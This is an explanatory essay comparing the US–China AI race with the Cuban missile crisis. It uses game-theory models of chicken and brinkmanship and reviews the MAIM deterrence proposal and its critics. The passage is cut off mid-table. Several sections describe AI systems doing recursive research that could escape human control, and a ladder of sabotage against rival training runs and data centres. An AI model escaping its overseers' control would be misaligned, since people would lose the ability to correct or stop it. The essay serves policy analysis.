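# Why a slow AI race differs from an acute crisis standoff

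## Crises, races and the game of chicken

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. Companies compete with one another, and governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat the result as a matter of national power. Writers often describe the race in Cold War terms, as a game of chicken in which each rival waits for the other to back down. Their usual precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American and Soviet governments had days to get out of a nuclear confrontation.

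The comparison between an AI race and a crisis standoff matters because people draw advice from it. Nerve, clear threats and quick contact between leaders matter a great deal in a two-week crisis, but they may matter less in a competition that lasts years. Judging how far the comparison holds requires a few ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and from the study of war and diplomacy.

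### The game of chicken

In the game's original form two drivers race towards each other along a straight road. Whoever swerves first loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear policies of East and West to this sport, and game theorists have since reduced it to a table of payoffs. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, their game-theoretic study of the missile crisis, value a win at 1 and a lone retreat at −1, and let the cost of a crash run as high as 10. With the crash at the top of that range the table looks like this (driver A's payoff comes first in each cell):

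| | B swerves | B drives straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is a game of chicken because each player prefers winning to a joint swerve, a joint swerve to backing down alone, and backing down alone to a crash. The last preference matters because a player who thinks backing down alone is worse than a crash will never swerve, and the rival can't use the threat of a crash to change that.

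Each driver's best move depends on what the other does. A should drive straight if B is sure to swerve, and swerve if B is sure to drive straight. The game therefore has two equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone) in which one driver yields and the other wins, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which driver yields. This is the reason for the old advice to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

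In a third equilibrium, both drivers leave their choice to chance. Let p be the probability that B drives straight. If A swerves, A gets 0 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, an average of −p. If A drives straight, the average is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10), or 1 − 11p. A will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good, so −p = 1 − 11p, which gives p = 0.1. The same calculation applies to B. Each driver therefore goes straight 10 per cent of the time, and they crash 1 per cent of the time. Both swerve 81 per cent of the time, and only one swerves in the remaining 18 per cent. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 they could both get by agreeing to swerve.

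For other payoffs the formula is p = W / (W + C − L), where W is the value of winning, L the loss from backing down alone and C the loss from a crash. If C rises from 10 to 100, p falls to 1 in 100 and the chance of a crash falls to 1 in 10,000. In this model, drivers are more careful when a crash would be worse. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that each driver knows what the other stands to lose, that both choose once and at the same time, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a swerve. In an AI race, swerving would mean stopping or slowing development when the rival might not.

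### Brinkmanship

The table leaves out time. Real confrontations last for days at least, and the parties use that time to frighten each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) gives the classic account of how they do it. A government that threatens to start a nuclear war in which it would itself perish is hard to believe, because it would rather not carry out the threat. Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance, in which the government starts a process that may end in disaster and that it does not fully control. In his example, a passenger in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both people aboard unless the other one rows will not be believed, but a passenger who starts rocking the boat may get the other to row.

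Brinkmanship means deliberately raising such a shared risk so that the rival yields first. Schelling described the brink as "a curved slope that one can stand on with some risk of slipping", rather than the sharp edge of a cliff. The slope gets steeper towards the chasm, and it is irregular, so neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how great the danger is. Brinkmanship depends on the slope because each step down adds some risk for both the climber and the partner at the other end of the rope. A sure-footed climber could step closer to a clean edge without endangering anyone, which would put no pressure on the partner.

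Schelling's list of what might cause the slip includes faulty information, misunderstanding, misuse of authority, panic and mechanical failure. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott (2023) count loss of self-control as well as accidents among the sources of risk.

Schelling also imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, a wrong number starts a war, and the owner cannot switch the box off until the rival complies. For this kind of threat, he wrote, the rival must be able to comply soon enough to keep the accumulated risk tolerable. A risk of 1 per cent a week, his own example, adds up to about 4 per cent over a month, 41 per cent over a year and 93 per cent over five years. Pressure that a government could bear for a fortnight would be close to suicidal if sustained for the length of an arms race. A rival in a long competition could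 still run this sort of risk, but only at a far lower rate, which would frighten people less.

The threatening side must also be able to remove the danger quickly once the rival gives in. Otherwise, as Dixit and colleagues point out, the rival gains nothing by giving in.

### October 1962

Political scientists have a definition of the setting in which such pressure works. *Project Info* states that the International Crisis Behavior Project began in 1975 with the aim of studying all military-security crises since the end of the First World War. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, its founders, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), hold that a state is in a foreign policy crisis when a change inside or outside the state leads its highest-level decision-makers to perceive three conditions: a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement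 in military hostilities. Because all three are perceptions, the deadline need not be real as long as the leaders believe in it. Researchers in this tradition use the term "near crisis" when the raised likelihood of fighting is missing. In an acute crisis, all three conditions hold and the confrontation lasts only days or weeks.

The Cuban case meets every part of the definition. According to Dixit and colleagues, in the late summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began to place missiles in Cuba that could hit Washington, along with longer-range ones that could hit most major American cities. It hoped to keep the work secret until the missiles were ready, which it expected by mid-November, but American aerial photographs revealed the sites. President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures on 16 October and convened a group of advisers, the ExComm, who argued in secret for most of a week. At first they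 seriously discussed only military action, from a strike on the missile sites to a full invasion. By 20 October a majority, 11 to 6 in a straw vote, preferred to begin with a naval blockade.

On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery on television and demanded that the Soviet Union stop its shipments and withdraw the missiles already in Cuba. The blockade took effect two days later. It was called a quarantine because international law required a declaration of war for a blockade. Soviet ships with the most sensitive cargo stopped or turned round. But Kennedy had set no deadline, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could stall and look for better terms. By Saturday 27 October American planners were preparing an air strike for Monday or Tuesday, and some commanders on both sides had gone beyond their orders. Kennedy sent a private offer that day and wanted an answer within 12 to 24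 hours. On Sunday morning Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to dismantle the missiles. He got American concessions in return, some of them secret.

To quantify the danger, Dixit and colleagues model chicken as a game with thirteen daily steps. Either side may concede on any day. If neither does, catastrophe may strike, with a probability that rises each day. If it doesn't, the game continues. Each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself, C, but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. On the last day, a side should concede if C is greater than L + W × q / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the rival concedes. If W and L are both 1, a leader who puts q at 0.5 should concede only if C exceeds 2, and one who puts it at 0.8 only if C exceeds 5. Confidence that the other side will concede therefore keeps both sides in the game. Players with a high C concede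 early, so the players left when the risk is greatest are those least willing to concede.

The economists' daily risk inputs start at 1 per cent, follow Kennedy's own estimate of 20 per cent for the day the quarantine began, and climb steeply at the end. In the solution, the risk of disaster is near 50 per cent on the Saturday, and the cumulative risk over the whole crisis is near 60 per cent. The economists call their inputs informed guesses, so these figures illustrate how fast the danger could mount rather than measure it. People at the time disagreed widely about the risk. A later estimate that some attribute to Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He came to believe the higher estimates were right after he learned how far the leaders had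 lost control.

Two of the model's assumptions matter more for the comparison with AI than its output does. The first is that the risk rises each day, and the second is that the crisis has a last day. The model makes disaster certain on 28 October if neither side concedes, on the reasoning that American invasion plans would then have gone ahead.

There is a serious objection to treating the crisis as a thirteen-day event. In June 2012, in The New York Times' *At 50, the Cuban Missile Crisis as Guide*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison likened the standoff between the United States and Iran to a Cuban missile crisis in slow motion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *13 days — and what was learned* (2012) replies that the original also happened in slow motion. By this account, it began with the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April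 1961, and lasted at least until Kennedy lifted the quarantine in late November 1962.

The longer dating explains things that the thirteen days cannot, such as why Fidel Castro was convinced that the Americans meant to invade. It also fits the slow ending, since the two governments did not settle the deal until 20 November. By Brecher and Wilkenfeld's conditions, though, the American crisis starts on 16 October, because until then Kennedy had suspicions about Cuba but no proof that gave him a limited time to respond. The two datings are compatible, because a rivalry can build for a year and a half and then, with little warning, leave a handful of people only a few days to decide. So a race that is slow today can still lead to an acute crisis later.

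### Arms races

Armed rivalry is ancient, but most scholars date the arms race to the nineteenth century, according to *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). By the 1840s industry had transformed how weapons were made, and as guns and ships changed faster, the urge to keep up with possible enemies grew.

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting purposes or mutual fear. The increase can be in numbers or quality. It has to be reciprocal, so Huntington excluded the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently unrelated to what any other power was building. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the same loop as action and reaction, in which one state arms out of fear, its rival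 sees this and arms too, and the first state then arms further. Huntington's exclusion matters for AI because a country can invest heavily in a technology for its own reasons without racing anyone.

An arms race and an acute crisis differ on at least five features.

| | Acute crisis | Arms race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Days or weeks | Years; between 3 and 26 for the finished races on Huntington's list |
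| Central decision | One choice that both sides recognise: hold out or back down | Many choices about budgets and designs, few of them decisive alone |
| Who decides | A head of government and a small circle of advisers | Ministries, legislatures, armed services and manufacturers |
| Visibility of moves | High for threats, which work only if the rival notices them | Partial; states have reasons to hide what they build and why |
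| Ending | One side yields, the two strike a bargain, or they fight | War, an arms control agreement, or a gradual fading out |

The row on visibility simplifies the most. The Cuban crisis began with a secret deployment and a secret discovery, and some of the decisive messages were private. But the quarantine could pressure Khrushchev only because he knew about it. In a race, a state can hide even its goal. Huntington noted that a state may announce an absolute aim, such as an impenetrable defence, and so obscure from its rivals how much superiority it wants.

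Manufacturers appear among the deciders because of an old argument that private arms makers exploit international conflicts to sell munitions. Philip Noel-Baker, a professor of international relations in London, made that argument in 1931, and Mahnken and colleagues cite him as its most forceful advocate.

There is some rough evidence on how arms races end. Huntington listed thirteen races from 1840 onwards, and the editor of a 1987 reprint by the Federation of American Scientists judged how each had turned out. Five ended in war, three ended in arms control, and four petered out; the race between the United States and the Soviet Union was still going on. By Huntington's dates, the races that ended in war lasted a little over five years on average, those that ended in arms control about eleven, and those that petered out twenty. These averages fit Huntington's argument that war becomes less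 likely as a race gets longer, but they are weak support for it. War cuts a race short, so races that end in war will tend to look brief whatever caused the fighting, and the five cases belong to only two wars, the First and Second World Wars. It is safer to conclude that a race can end in any of these ways and that even the shortest on the list lasted three years.

### Where the AI race departs from the crisis

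The AI race appears to be a slow race, a competition over years in which each side builds up capability in many small steps. Four differences between a slow race and an acute crisis determine whether the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 apply to AI.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew what backing down would involve, and by the last weekend of the Cuban missile crisis they knew roughly when it had to happen. The AI race has no agreed moment for backing down. Its moves are also harder to interpret. A missile site is a military installation even if its owner calls it defensive, while a new data centre may be ordinary commercial investment, a bid for dominance, or both.

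The two leaders in 1962 could order their own side to stop, even if they could not be sure that every officer would obey. In AI, private companies set much of the pace, especially the frontier developers, which train the most capable models, so a government that wanted to slow down would first have to get its own firms to cooperate. A rival government also has trouble seeing how far the work has got, because much of the progress takes place in software and research inside company premises, whereas aircraft could photograph launch sites in Cuba.

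## Three views of the AI race

AI strategy researchers disagree about how closely a race lasting years resembles a confrontation lasting days. Some see a standoff in which each government threatens the other's AI projects. Others think AI advances too gradually, and among too many developers, for such threats to work. A third group expects years of slow competition to produce a sudden crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. The three groups disagree largely about whether one country could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, and whether its rival might believe it could even if it couldn't.

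### The race as a standoff

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the fullest case for treating the AI race as a standoff. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the attacker's own destruction.

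The argument starts from what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated it in reply to critics six months after the original paper, and emphasised speed of invention. Such a country could field new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might even escape nuclear deterrence, because a state that can stop its rival's missiles no longer has to fear them. Most military gaps harm the weaker side but are bearable. Hendrycks and Khoja think this one would allow complete domination. They also think promises of peaceful use would reassure nobody, and give American assurances to Russia as an example.

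The danger is urgent because of a possible intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous research. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but a recursion could widen the gap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier developers are planning for a recursion, and that no state can base its security on the hope that they will fail.

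A failed project could threaten a rival as much as a successful one, so the rival has reason to stop it in either case. During a recursion, people would oversee little of the work, and the resulting system might escape everyone's control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to run that risk anyway because they fear losing. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

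Rivals also have the means, at least for now. The most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could hold up the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs for the race.

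Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options against a rival's AI project on a ladder, so that the state can start low and climb only if the rival carries on. The bottom rung is espionage, to learn how far the rival's project has got. Next comes covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run to make the model worse. Above that are open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's power supply, and then physical strikes on the data centres. At the top are broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival another chance to stop and shows that the saboteur is willing to go further.

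Ideally, no state has to climb the escalation ladder. A government considering a bid for dominance would see that its rivals could detect the project and wreck it before it finished, so the large sum it spent would be wasted. It would do better to develop AI more slowly, avoid the methods its rivals fear most and let them verify that it is doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all recursion. They also expect the threat to move governments towards inspecting each other's data centres, since wary states won't accept a halt on development unless they can detect cheating and respond to it.

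Accounts of the proposal have differed on when a state would act against a rival's AI project. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which explains MAIM for general readers, says a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", while Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM rests on preemption. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes back after an attack, so peace depends on its weapons surviving the first strike. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project that it sees as an imminent threat to its survival, before the rival can use the result, so it doesn't need a surviving arsenal. The victim doesn't even have to know who sabotaged its project, because states are deterred by the expectation of sabotage.

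"Preemption" may be too generous a word for sabotaging an unfinished AI project. Students of war usually reserve it for striking a rival that is about to attack. An attack is preventive when a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Sabotage looks more like prevention, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote of "preventive sabotage" in their original summary. The difference affects how believable the threat is, because a state that fears a future disadvantage can usually wait another month, while one that expects an attack tomorrow loses little by striking today.

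A conditional threat suits a long rivalry better than Schelling's roulette wheel, which carries a risk every day. MAIM adds little danger until someone crosses a red line, a stated limit that is meant to trigger a response when crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can build a verifiable one. In the meantime, they ask governments to make the escalation ladder known, to keep discussing which developments would bring which response, and to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see an escalation. They don't think the red lines have to be precise.

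Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the objection that MAIM is too dangerous. They argue that the incentive to sabotage comes from superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Without agreed steps for escalation and some way to check on each other, governments would act on it early, in secret and on poor information. A country with a weak AI programme and no hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work might prefer war.

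### A competition too gradual for crisis logic

The standoff view assumes that somebody can win. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that in past superpower arms races, a new weapon gave its inventor only a temporary advantage before it spread to every country with the means to build it. Digital technology is easier to copy than a weapon, so AI should spread even faster. The essay therefore predicts an open-ended competition in which a brief lead brings little reward.

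Two works from RAND, an American policy research institute, propose the marathon as a better image of the AI race. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon of diffusion, in which success depends on how widely a country uses AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps the sprint for the most advanced systems but adds a long contest to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that slows down to prevent a serious accident may be gaining ground, even though slowing down would lose a game of chicken.

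Other critics grant that superintelligence could be decisive but doubt that MAIM would restrain anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis set out seven conditions for successful deterrence. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but argues that their scheme meets few of the conditions.

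| Condition | Abecassis's finding on MAIM |
| --- | --- |
| The rival can't take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | Unmet; capabilities advance broadly and in small increments |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Unmet; foreign governments would struggle to track the work |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Unmet; the proposal doesn't define the line precisely |
| It is credibly able to carry out the threat | Doubtful; sabotage would probably only delay a project |
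| It is credibly willing to do so | Doubtful for open attacks, though a ladder may help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the likely gain | Doubtful; the gain could be world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain; leaders may be cautious, or desperate |

He considers the red lines the main failure. AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a state can use salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to justify a response. The plan is also circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

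The evidence suggests but does not prove that sabotage would fall short. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. AI hardware may differ from site to site and belong to several organisations, and operators can switch off the power once an attack begins. Abecassis also reports on two strategy games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped in the games he saw. He calls this a limited sample, and such games can only reflect what their players and designers already believe about sabotage.

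Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that it will end up worse off even if the project succeeds. Strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on denial, but if sabotage only delays a project, a rival has good reason to accept the delay for a chance at world dominance. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would then have to fall back on threats of punishment, such as attacks on targets outside AI or even general war.

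In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related point more starkly. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a successful attack, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt.

Suppose a state would gain G by finishing its programme, sabotage has a probability s of stopping it, and successful sabotage would do damage D beyond the loss of the programme. If the state gives up, it gets 0. If it carries on, its expected gain is (1 − s) × G − s × D. When D is zero, carrying on is the better choice at any s below 1. To make the state stop, its rival must threaten a D larger than G × (1 − s) / s, which is one ninth of G if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten and all of G if it succeeds half the time. In chicken terms, losing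 a programme to sabotage is hardly worse than backing down alone, so a threat of sabotage does little to deter a state unless it carries some danger of a wider war.

The calculation leaves out the money that a state saves by stopping early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its aims. They also doubt that any government would continue in the face of the response they describe. But slowing a state and exposing its aims is a weaker result than deterring it, because the state may still finish.

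The commentary also calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warns that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Two members of the RAND team have since proposed other ways to achieve stability. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry and what it depends on more resilient. Their plan directly conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain easy to sabotage.

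Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They find four missing: a clear red line, a visible attack, an attacker whom the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. They also doubt that the ability to counterattack would survive a first strike, that a counterattack would succeed, and that people would keep control of the weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this list describes retaliation, which MAIM doesn't use. Their objection answers the points about identifying the attacker and surviving a first strike. It is a much weaker answer to doubts about the threat's credibility, because the victim of a preemptive attack can also retaliate.

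Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who ordered the sabotage of an American project would have to judge American superintelligence worse than a nuclear war before the superintelligence existed. Present norms would also make the order harder to give, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

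The feared dominance might never arrive either. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind. Progress was coming at a manageable pace, and they thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In the comments under their essay, a defender of MAIM replied that a small gap in time could still become a large gap in capability during recursive self-improvement. The defender also suggested that theft is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. If so, espionage might achieve much of what MAIM is meant to achieve without military force, which would make the rivalry look much less like the Cuban missile crisis.

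Katja Grace, lead author of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, questions whether AI development is a race at all. Companies and governments are plainly hurrying, but an arms race in her sense requires that hurrying be the best selfish move, and she doesn't think that is clear. She compares the situation to cities that each rush to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city gains nothing by being first if its horse holds soldiers.

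Suppose, for illustration, that rushing raises a country's chance of winning a prize worth 10 by 40 percentage points, and its chance of a disaster worth −100 by 5 points. The expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 5, so the country should slow down whatever its rival does. In chicken, a driver who swerves alone loses, but under Grace's assumptions slowing down alone may be a country's best move. The rival has the same reason to slow down, which would leave more room for agreement than the racers suppose. Her argument is about what would be wise, so it can't be used to predict how governments will behave if they misjudge their own interests.

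Another difficulty is that private firms drive AI development. Abecassis suggests that a government may let them proceed because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. He proposes moving the red lines much earlier, to advanced chip manufacture or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which rivals can monitor more easily. But limits set that early would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

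### Slow races and sudden crises

An AI race can change how governments behave in other disputes, even if no single step in the race is worth fighting over. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races risks losing to its rival, starting a war and losing human control of AI. In their account, war can start without any government adopting a strategy of threats.

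Part of the danger is overconfidence. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI has no obvious unit to count, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments may each conclude that they are ahead. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, since a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. If both sides expect to win, both have a reason to hold out, as in the thirteen-day model of the Cuban crisis.

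Fear can do the same damage. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile, and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. Their argument therefore assumes less than MAIM does, since it requires only that leaders think superintelligence might deliver dominance, even if it never arrives.

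A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think. Weaker states that felt they were losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Kennedy's advisers had most of a week to settle on a blockade during the Cuban missile crisis, but leaders in a crisis moving at machine speed might have less than an afternoon.

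Rendall and colleagues doubt that, for now, one power would attack another to stop its AI programme, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But the researchers think governments might still *risk* a nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. For leaders who saw this, the situation would meet all three of Brecher and Wilkenfeld's conditions for a crisis.

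A more familiar dispute, over Taiwan, could also start a war. The United States and China already contest the island's status, and it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. On this account, an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure that the United States and China are racing at all. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The American government has loosened its limits on chip exports more than once, which would be odd in an all-out race. They worry that talk of a race could start one. This would be a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. If the United States speeds up because it believes China is racing, China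 may feel compelled to race too.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. He compares the companies to the Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can police. He thinks the race between the superpowers is more dangerous, and he compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

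The comparison rests largely on Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that proved very good at finding software flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls, and combined several flaws in the core of Linux to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so Ferguson assumed an American monopoly would last at least six months. In May 2026, Anthropic also urged the government to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that with tighter export controls, America would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector.

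Ferguson then considers Xi Jinping's perspective. Xi could reasonably suppose that the United States will act before China finishes its arms build-up, and that every month of waiting raises the risk of an American cyberattack. He may therefore decide to move first. The obvious target is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, because China can't make the most advanced chips at scale and nearly all of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Drawing on Eyck Freymann's work, Ferguson suggests that China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. An American president would then have to accept the claim or confront it, which is much closer to a game of chicken than anything in the preceding years of chip-making and model training.

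He also thinks American deterrence is weak. The war with Iran had used up an alarming share of certain munitions, and the old threat to destroy TSMC's factories if China took Taiwan is not credible when America's own lead in AI depends on them. He expects what he calls the "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" and believes the world is much closer to it than most experts assume. He thinks those who expect Xi to wait for Taiwan's January 2028 election misread both Xi and his incentives.

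This argument is well documented on the American side but mostly inferred on the Chinese side. Ferguson cites an article in which Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, called for research on the risks of frontier technology and special protection for strategic assets. That is consistent with a government afraid of attack, but it isn't evidence of an intent to seize a chip industry. The historical parallel also fits poorly, since the American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb, not when it attacked to break the monopoly. Ferguson admits that the analogy is imperfect. He thinks American self-restraint did much to keep the late 1940s safe, and he sees far less of it in Washington today.

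Both papers recommend cooperation rather than more nerve. Ferguson wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the two governments to agree on arms control that covers AI. He thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed, although the Soviets put off arms limitation until they had caught up. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on AI safety and sharing the results even with rivals, since no country gains when another loses control of its systems.

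### The three views on the four differences

| | Standoff | Gradual competition | Sudden crises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a moment to back down? | Yes, when a rival begins an intelligence recursion or comes close to one | No clear one; each step is small | Perhaps none for years, then one that arrives within days |
| Can rivals tell investment from escalation? | In the cases that matter; fully autonomous AI research is a bid for dominance | Rarely; a better coding model also advances AI research | Poorly, so ordinary investment can feed fear |
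| Who can back down? | Governments, under a threat that also reaches private data centres | Governments in principle, though they may let firms press on for fear of losing | Companies and governments, which for Ferguson means an agreement at each level |
| Can rivals see each other's progress? | Well enough by espionage, and better with inspection | Poorly; even developers can't predict what a new model will do | Poorly, so each side may overrate its chances or fear a sudden defeat |

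## Whether there is a moment to back down

In the game of chicken, a driver backs down by turning the wheel, and the other driver sees it. In October 1962, the Soviet Union could either keep its missiles in Cuba or remove them. An AI developer could back down in many ways, such as delaying a training run, keeping a finished model from the public, or no longer using AI in its own research. Any of these steps could be temporary or permanent, and a rival might not count any of them as backing down. Two sides can't make threats or trade concessions over a stopping point unless they roughly agree on where it is.

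### Focal points and salami tactics

Schelling, the theorist of brinkmanship, also studied how people reach the same answer without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Noon is no better than 11.40, but people expect others to think of it. In a rivalry, a focal point is a stopping place that both sides can recognise as the obvious one without agreeing on it first.

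Good focal points differ in kind from what lies beyond them. One of Schelling's examples was poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. Both sides could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a limit of "some gas" would have left each side guessing how much, where and against whom.

AI progress has few natural stopping points. A government could cap training runs at 10^26 arithmetic operations, a round number that is easy to remember, but a model trained just above the cap would be hardly more capable than one trained just below it. Uranium enrichment, the central measure in the dispute with Iran, is also a matter of degree, though inspectors can at least measure it.

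Where there is no obvious stopping place, a rival can use salami tactics. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrated them with a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and wades about without going deeper. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step is much worse than what they have just tolerated.

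A large threat is of little use against small steps. Parents who had threatened to end a holiday would look absurd doing it because their child got wet feet. A government that had threatened to bomb a data centre would look just as absurd doing it over a slightly better coding model.

### A race in monthly steps

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how small steps change the game. Every month, each of two sides either pushes ahead with AI or holds. A side that pushes while the other holds gains a one-month lead, worth 0.1 to the leader and −0.1 to the other. If both push or both hold, neither gains a lead. Pushing also creates some risk of a catastrophe that month, which would be worth −10 to each side.

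Suppose each push adds 0.25 percentage points of risk. If only one side pushes, each side loses 0.0025 × 10 = 0.025 on average from the added risk, so the side that pushes gets 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 and the side that holds gets −0.1 − 0.025 = −0.125. If both push, the leads cancel and each loses 0.05. The last column of the table covers a more dangerous race, in which one side's push adds 0.5 points of risk but pushes by both add 2.5 in total, perhaps because a close contest makes both drop their safety checks.

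| What the sides do in a month | Payoffs to A and B if each push adds 0.25 points | Payoffs to A and B if one push adds 0.5 points and two add 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
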